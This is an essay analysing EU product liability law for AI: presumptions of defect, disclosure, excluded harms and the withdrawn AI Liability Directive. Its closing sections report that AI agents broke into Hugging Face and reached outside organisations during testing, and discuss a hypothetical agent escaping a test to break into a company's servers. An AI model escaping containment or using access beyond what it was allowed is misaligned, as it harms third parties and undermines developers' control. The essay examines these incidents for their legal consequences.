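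Proof in one case may also help later claimants. Under recital 30, a court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The Court of Justice did this with pacemakers in *Boston Scientific* (2015). The recital concerns products that people expect to be especially safe, such as life-sustaining medical devices, so it would not cover most chatbots. Where it does apply to software, it should help claimants a great deal, because every user of a version has the same product.

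### Can a breach of the AI Act prove a defect?

A breach of safety law leads to a presumption of defect only if the requirement was mandatory and was intended to protect against the risk that materialised. The obvious candidates are the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which require risk management, suitable training data, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Suppose a diagnostic system misses cancers on dark skin because its developer trained it almost entirely on pale skin. A breach of the data rules would be relevant because they are meant to protect against that risk, whereas a failure to enter the system in the EU's public register would not be, because registration is not meant to prevent missed diagnoses.

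The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they run. Although missing logs do not injure anyone, recital 46 expressly applies the presumption to products without the logging functions the law requires, so a developer cannot benefit from building a system that keeps no records.

These high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as sorting job applications, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, confirms both dates and attributes the delay partly to a shortage of technical standards, with only one published by then.

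The directive applies from 9 December 2026, but claimants cannot rely on a breach of the high-risk rules until almost a year later in one group and almost 20 months later in the other. Under the amended Article 111, the rules cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a medical AI product launched in 2027 and never redesigned could stay outside them indefinitely.

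Early claimants can still use other safety laws. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation has applied since 2021 and covers software intended for diagnosis or treatment. The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025, including one on systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm. A claimant could also argue that the public is already entitled to expect the safeguards in the postponed rules. This could help her prove a defect under the general test but would not give her a presumption of defectiveness.

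The duties on general-purpose models, in force since August 2025, will rarely help an injured person. As Nannini and colleagues explain, they bind the provider of the model, while the high-risk duties bind the provider of the system built on it. Many, such as the duty to have a copyright policy, have nothing to do with physical safety. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, but the AI Act defines it as harm that can spread on a large scale, so this duty is probably not meant to prevent harm like one patient's overdose. The duty to tell companies that build on a model about its limitations is more likely to help, since a company cannot design around a weakness it does not know about. However, it is unsettled whether this duty is a product safety requirement.

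A regulator's findings could spare a claimant some of the work. Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions that include medical devices. The office must publish its decisions on breaches, including the company's name. A claimant could cite such a decision, but she has no right to see the case file. The office can also close a case without finding a breach if the company promises to comply.

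Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk AI agents cannot currently satisfy the AI Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Once those requirements apply, a person injured by such an agent might find it easier to prove a breach of them than to prove what went wrong inside the system.

### When proof is excessively difficult

The presumption in Article 10(4) is the most important one for AI. A court presumes a defect, a causal link, or both if the claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving them after disclosure and shows that they are likely. Recital 48 names machine learning as a source of the complexity that can cause such difficulties. The claimant has to give arguments for why proof is too difficult, but does not have to prove that it is, or explain how the AI system works or why its features make causation hard to establish. The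 company can dispute any of these points.

How much the "likely" standard helps a claimant depends on the country, because national law sets the ordinary standard of proof. German judges must be convinced enough to have no reasonable doubt, though some theoretical doubt may remain. Irish courts require only that a fact be more likely than not.

### The medication app in court

Suppose the user of the Dutch firm's medication app lives in Germany and sues there. She has a screenshot of the app showing a dose of two tablets instead of one, and a hospital letter recording an overdose. The firm replies that her pharmacy sent the app the wrong dose.

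The screenshot and letter should make her claim plausible. She asks for the message from the pharmacy, the tests the firm ran before the update, and any similar complaints. The firm objects that the complaints contain other patients' health data and that the tests reveal trade secrets. The court orders a list of complaints without names and lets only a few people see the tests.

If the firm refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. An overdose is a typical result of an app giving wrong doses, so the court should also presume that the defect caused her overdose, unless it agrees with the Swedish insurers about combining presumptions.

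Suppose the firm complies. Its list includes three similar complaints, and its tests never covered the abbreviation on her prescription. But the firm did not keep the pharmacy's message, and the pharmacy has deleted its copy. The model's developer has withdrawn the version she used, and the new version makes the same mistake only occasionally. She cannot rely on the high-risk rules, because the firm launched the app in early 2027. A court-appointed expert estimates a 60% probability that the app misread the prescription.

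The injured woman would lose under Germany's ordinary standard of proof, because a 40% chance that the pharmacy made the mistake leaves a serious doubt. Under Article 10(4), the court could find that the model's withdrawal makes proof excessively difficult and that a defect is likely. It would then presume the defect, and the firm would have to disprove it. In Ireland, a 60% chance that the model was defective could be enough for her to win without any presumption.

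The percentage is invented, and courts rarely put a number on such doubts. The directive does not set a percentage for "likely" either. The word most naturally means more likely than not, but a court could require somewhat more, or accept less where several explanations compete and a defect is the strongest.

### Can a claimant show likelihood without understanding the system?

Someone who cannot explain how an AI system works may also be unable to show that a defect was likely, in which case Article 10(4) would not help the people it is meant for.

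A claimant can show that an AI system was likely at fault without explaining why it failed. For example, an expert could give a medication app the same prescription 1,000 times and count the errors. If the app doubled the dose in 40 of those runs, that would show it could have done the same for the claimant, even if nobody knew why. Complaints from other users can provide the same kind of evidence.

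Expert testing can help an injured person only if the relevant version of the software still exists and someone can pay the expert, whose fee may exceed a small claim. Article 9 covers evidence that the company holds or can compile, but it is unclear whether a court could use it to make a company run an old model for new tests. Testing also does little to resolve doubts about causation that lie outside the software. For example, a patient whose cancer an app missed must still show that an earlier diagnosis would probably have helped, which is a medical question.

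### Do the presumptions reverse the burden of proof?

Industry groups fear that the directive's presumptions come close to reversing the burden of proof. In *Lausuntopyyntö tuotevastuudirektiivin täytäntöönpanoa koskevasta työryhmämietinnöstä* (2026), the Finnish pharmaceutical industry association Lääketeollisuus ry insists that the burden belongs to the claimant and that presumptions may ease it only in limited, complex cases. Medicoindustrien (2026), which represents Danish medical device companies, objects that the combined effect of EU rules is to shift risk onto companies and encourage litigation. Swedish Medtech expects law firms and investors who fund lawsuits for profit to benefit most.

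Suppose a court sees a 60% chance that a product was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the injury. The chance that both are true is only 36%, yet Article 10(4) would allow the court to presume both. To rebut a legal presumption in Germany, a company normally has to prove the opposite to the full standard of proof, which may be impossible if the developer understands the model no better than anyone else.

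Courts that use the more-likely-than-not standard already judge each element separately, so they can reach the same result without a presumption. The rule is also meant to avoid reversing the burden of proof (Recital 48). Under a full reversal, a claimant whose claim is only 20% likely to be true would win if the company could not disprove it, whereas under the directive she would lose because a defect was not likely. The industry's objection is fair in the remaining cases, where the burden in practice passes to the company once the claimant has shown likelihood. The justification is that the company designed the product, chose what to record and could have tested it.

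Finnish district courts resolved fewer than five product liability compensation cases a year between 2021 and 2024, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). The guide expects the new rules on presumptions and disclosure to contribute to an increase.

### National differences

Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts dropped the word "excessive" from "excessive difficulties", so a claimant would only have to face difficulties in proving her case. Almost anyone suing over an AI product could meet that condition, but she would still have to show that the product was likely defective or that a defect likely caused the harm. Reed Smith doubts that the directive permits this change, probably rightly, because Article 10 leaves member states no choice. The European Justice Forum, a business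 group, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

Sweden will also be late. The government's draft, *En ny produktansvarslag*, set 9 December 2026 as the starting date, but the parliamentary committee that backed the bill on 19 November expected it to apply from 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

Some states are writing new disclosure rules, while others are relying on their existing procedure. In Finland, a working group proposed adding a specific disclosure duty to the Product Liability Act, and the justice ministry sent its report out for comment (Oikeusministeriö, 2026). Denmark's draft follows the directive closely, and Danish courts can already order both parties and outsiders to produce documents. In Belgium, Article 877 of the Judicial Code lets a judge order a party or a third party to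 hand over a document that they appear to hold, and the government accepts that the directive goes further. Article 877 is poorly suited to evidence that a company must first compile, such as a list of every time its AI system made the same mistake.

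## Which AI harms are left out, and what did the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive change?

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive compensates only certain kinds of harm, even when an AI system is proven defective. Article 6 lists death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Victims of any other harm must rely on other law, some of which the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made easier to use.

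### What the directive compensates

Personal injury includes psychological harm, but recital 21 of the Directive limits this to medically recognised and certified conditions that affect a person's general state of health. A teenager who develops clinical depression after months of talking to a companion chatbot could therefore claim compensation, but a user who was only upset or embarrassed by a chatbot could not.

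Damage to property is covered unless the owner uses the property exclusively for work. Data is excluded if it has any professional use, a stricter rule that Recital 22 justifies by the risk of too many lawsuits. If a faulty AI agent ruins a freelance photographer's only laptop, she can claim for the laptop and her holiday pictures, but not for the photographs she took for clients. If she can restore the holiday pictures from a free backup, she has no material loss for them.

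A claimant can recover all the material losses that follow from such damage, including medical bills, lost income and the cost of recovering files. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law, as it did under the 1985 directive. So does compensation for relatives, and national rules on grief differ widely. Germany has let close relatives claim for grief only since 2017, and the Netherlands only since 2019. These differences could matter a great deal to parents who blame a chatbot for a child's suicide.

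The new directive also removes two limits on compensation. The 1985 directive did not cover the first €500 of property damage. It also let states set a cap, of no less than €70 million, on a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products with the same defect. Germany set its cap at €85 million. Article 15 prohibits such caps. This ban matters more for AI than for most goods, since a single defect in a chatbot could injure thousands of people.

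Suppose the user of the Dutch firm's medication app fainted after her overdose and broke a €300 watch. She can recover her lost wages, any hospital costs she paid herself, and the value of the watch. The 1985 directive would not have covered the watch. If her health insurer paid the hospital, the insurer can take over that part of her claim under Article 5, even though it is a company.

### What the directive leaves out

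Suppose she asks an AI shopping agent for one concert ticket and it buys ten, wasting €2,000 on tickets she cannot return. Her loss is purely economic because the agent has not damaged her health, belongings or files. Under recital 24, such a loss does not by itself trigger liability, so however badly the company built the agent, she has no claim under the directive.

Under Recital 24, discrimination and privacy breaches do not by themselves trigger liability. If a recruitment system rejects a woman because of her sex, she cannot claim under the Directive for not getting the job. If the rejection made her clinically depressed, she would have a personal injury, but she would still have to persuade a court that an unfair ranking makes a product unsafe. If a chatbot reveals a user's medical history, the user cannot claim for the disclosure itself, because it does not destroy or corrupt any data.

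Companies cannot claim for their own losses. If a defective AI controller sets fire to a bakery, the family living upstairs can claim for their furniture, but the company that owns the bakery cannot claim for its ovens. A self-employed baker could not claim for the ovens either, because they are used only for business.

The directive also excludes damage to the defective product itself. If faulty software built in by the manufacturer steers a self-driving car into a wall, the owner cannot claim for the car. She can claim for it if the faulty software came from another company and she installed it without the manufacturer's involvement. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, argues that this exclusion severely reduces the directive's use for AI accidents, where the machine may be the most valuable thing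 destroyed.

### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (COM(2022) 496) dealt with fault-based claims under national law. It would have helped people use their existing rights to compensation, without creating a new one, by giving them access to evidence and presuming one link in the chain of causation.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI triage system on children, although the instructions limit it to adults. The system automatically puts a seriously ill child at the back of the queue. The parents would have to prove three links:

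1. The hospital breached a duty of care by ignoring the instructions.
2. That breach led to the system's wrong ranking.
3. The wrong ranking harmed the child.

Article 4 of the proposal would have let the court presume the second link if the duty was meant to prevent this kind of harm and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the ranking. The parents would still have had to prove the first and third links, and the hospital could have rebutted the presumption.

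Article 3 covered evidence about high-risk systems. The parents could have asked the hospital for it before suing, and if the hospital refused, a court could have ordered disclosure. If the parents had sued only the hospital, the court could still have ordered the system's developer to hand over records, once the parents had made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the hospital. If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the relevant duty.

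| | The directive | The proposed AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Individuals | Individuals, companies and public bodies |
| Harm | Injury, property and private data | Any harm that national law compensates |
| Defendants | Manufacturers and some others in the supply chain | Anyone at fault, including organisations that use AI |
| Is fault necessary? | No | Yes |
| Evidence | From the defendant, about any product | From providers and users of high-risk systems, even before a lawsuit |
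| Possible presumptions | Defect, causal link or both | Link between fault and AI output; fault after a refusal to disclose |
| More generous national rules | Generally prohibited | Allowed |

The presumption of causation had several limits. For systems that were not high-risk, it applied only if causation would be excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. A claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system had to show a breach of particular AI Act requirements, such as those on training data or human oversight. Those requirements now start in December 2027 at the earliest, so this part of the proposal would have had little effect before then.

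### Which gaps would it have narrowed?

The proposed AI Liability Directive covered companies, so it would have helped the bakery company. It would also have helped people harmed by careless use of a product that wasn't defective. The triage system may be safe for adults, and the hospital is not its manufacturer, so the parents might have no claim under the Product Liability Directive.

Under the proposed AI Liability Directive, the rejected job applicant would have gained access to evidence about the recruitment system, which counts as high-risk. But recital 15 excluded damage caused by a human decision for which the AI system only supplied information or advice. An employer could therefore have argued that a recruiter read the ranking and then decided independently. The same recital might have hindered claims by people who injured themselves by following a chatbot's advice, although a patient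 who follows a dosing instruction hardly makes her own assessment.

The proposal would have done little to help the buyer recover the €2,000 spent on unwanted tickets. It covered only non-contractual claims, while the buyer has a contract with the agent's provider. It also left each country to decide which losses to compensate. French law compensates economic loss caused by fault, but German law generally requires harm to a protected interest such as health or property.

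Bertolini doubts that the proposed AI Liability Directive would have achieved much even within its scope. Claimants would have had to prove a lot to obtain a limited presumption, and he expected courts to turn to more familiar national rules instead. That criticism is persuasive for the presumption but less so for disclosure, because access to a developer's records before a lawsuit would have helped people decide whether to sue. The Product Liability Directive leaves such access to national law.

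### Why the Commission withdrew it

In 2020 Parliament called for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission chose a milder proposal two years later, partly because AI products that could endanger the public at large were not yet widely available. It planned to reconsider strict liability and compulsory insurance five years after the new rules took effect.

Work on the proposal stopped until the EU had adopted the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024) then updated the text to match the Act, for example by replacing "users" with "deployers". In September 2024 Parliament's research service published an impact study. According to the European Parliament's timeline of the proposal, *AI liability directive*, the study recommended covering general-purpose AI and other software, combining fault-based with strict liability, and turning the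 directive into a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. The study also found that the Commission had not sufficiently analysed the policy options, according to *Tackling AI liability* by the law firm Linklaters.

On 11 February 2025 the European Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. The annex to its work programme, *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), gives the reason as "No foreseeable agreement" and says the Commission will assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. The announcement followed a Paris summit at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but considers that the proposal already had poor prospects.

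Parliament was divided over the withdrawal. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led its work on the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty and leaving companies with 27 national systems, as SCL's *European Commission issues work programme for 2025* reports. In May 2025, however, Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. On 16 July the Commission decided to withdraw the proposal, and the EU's Official Journal published the notice on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

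Supporters and opponents of the withdrawal both claimed to be preventing fragmentation. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, argued that the proposal would have produced different rules across the EU. Her argument had some merit, because the proposal left fault and damage to national law and let states be more generous to claimants. But withdrawing it left those national laws as different as before and dropped the proposed common minimum rules on evidence and proof.

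In a study published eight days after the Commission's July meeting, Bertolini agreed partly with each side. He predicted that withdrawal would cause fragmentation, but thought it would be even worse to adopt the proposal unchanged, because that would bring similar problems and obstruct a better law later. He preferred strict liability for high-risk AI, with victims claiming from a single operator, defined as whoever controls the system and benefits economically from it. That operator could then recover costs from other companies in the supply chain. Victims would not have to work out which company caused the harm, but operators would have to pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented.

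His prediction of separate national rules has some support. Germany already had a law on automated driving, and he cited an Italian AI bill as another example. Italy passed that bill in September 2025. The law authorises the government to write special rules on the burden of proof in claims over AI.

### What injured people can use instead

Article 2 of the directive preserves other claims under national law, so the directive's exclusions do not prevent anyone from suing on another basis. Fault-based liability is the most general alternative, and some countries already ease the burden of proof. In a 1968 case about a contaminated vaccine that had killed a farmer's chickens, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer must disprove fault once the claimant has shown that a defective product caused the damage. Businesses such as the bakery company can rely on that rule.

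The woman with ten concert tickets would turn to her contract. EU law on digital services entitles consumers to have a faulty service corrected, pay less for it or end the contract. If the agent costs €20 a month, a refund would cover little of a €2,000 loss. Whether she can recover the rest depends on national rules on damages and on the provider's terms, which must not be unfair to consumers. If the agent had bought shoes online, she could normally have returned them within 14 days, but that right does not cover tickets for events on fixed dates.

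People have stronger rights under data protection law. Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them claim for both financial loss and distress, and an organisation that broke the rules avoids liability only if it proves that it was not responsible for the damage. The Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that the distress need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, but that a breach without damage is not enough. The user whose chatbot revealed her medical history therefore has a claim under the GDPR that she does not have under the directive.

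Under anti-discrimination law, once a rejected applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. But those facts can be hard to obtain. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information can count against the employer. The disclosure rules in the AI Liability Directive could have made such facts easier to obtain.

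Outside employment, EU law prohibits racial and sex discrimination in access to goods and services, but not discrimination based on age, religion, disability or sexual orientation. The Commission proposed extending the law to these grounds in 2008, but the annex that announced the end of the AI Liability Directive lists that proposal as blocked too. Someone refused a loan by an AI system because of her age may therefore have to rely on national law.

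### The dispute in 2026

AI agents revived the argument over liability. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission was looking into incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached external organisations during testing. At a summit in Dublin in October, Virkkunen repeatedly said the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

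Parliament debated the question in Strasbourg on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. But her political group is divided, and Voss, another member of it, proposed an international inspection system that would include liability requirements.

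Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal, saying that the Commission had supported the directive but national governments were very reluctant (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already covered certain aspects of liability.

The AI Act is meant to prevent harm, and regulators can fine companies that break it. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the act, objects that fines do not compensate victims. He is right, so the AI Act cannot fully meet a demand for compensation. But the Product Liability Directive already meets part of that demand. Van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Under the directive, an AI company is liable for a comparable accident on the same terms as the charger's manufacturer. The argument for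 a new act is stronger for the harms that the directive excludes.

Renew Europe, the liberal group in Parliament, has also raised the matter. At a seminar on 10 November it heard from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after using chatbots on Character.AI. In *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), the group treats the assessment that the Commission promised in 2025 as still open, and asks how easily families can obtain redress. The 2024 directive covers a child's death, but the parents' main difficulty would be proving that the chatbot was defective and caused the death. A revived AI Liability Directive would require them to prove fault instead of a defect.

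### Could a company claim for a break-in during testing?

The Hugging Face incident happened before the directive applied. Suppose that in 2027 an unreleased AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a European company's servers. The company spends €300,000 investigating the attack and rebuilding its systems.

It almost certainly has no claim under the directive, because only individuals can be injured persons. Its files and servers are also used only for business, so the directive does not cover damage to them. The cost of an investigation that does not result from covered damage is a pure economic loss, which is not covered either. These obstacles would remain even if the agent had been on sale for years.

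A private individual whose family photographs the agent deleted from the same servers can claim for that kind of damage. But because the agent was unreleased, the developer could still use the defence for products that it has neither placed on the market nor put into service.

That defence is not always available. A company puts a product into service when it first uses the product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A developer that already used the agent for everyday work in its Dublin office might therefore be liable, while one that only tested it on servers in California probably would not be.

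The company could still sue for negligence under national law, arguing that a careful developer would have contained the agent better. The AI Liability Directive would have let it use the presumption of causation, but probably not the disclosure rules unless the agent counted as a high-risk system. The company would mainly have had to prove that the developer was careless, which the proposal left to the claimant in most cases. Van Sparrentak's idea might extend strict liability to testing. That would help the individual who lost her photographs, but it would help the company only if the new act also let businesses claim.
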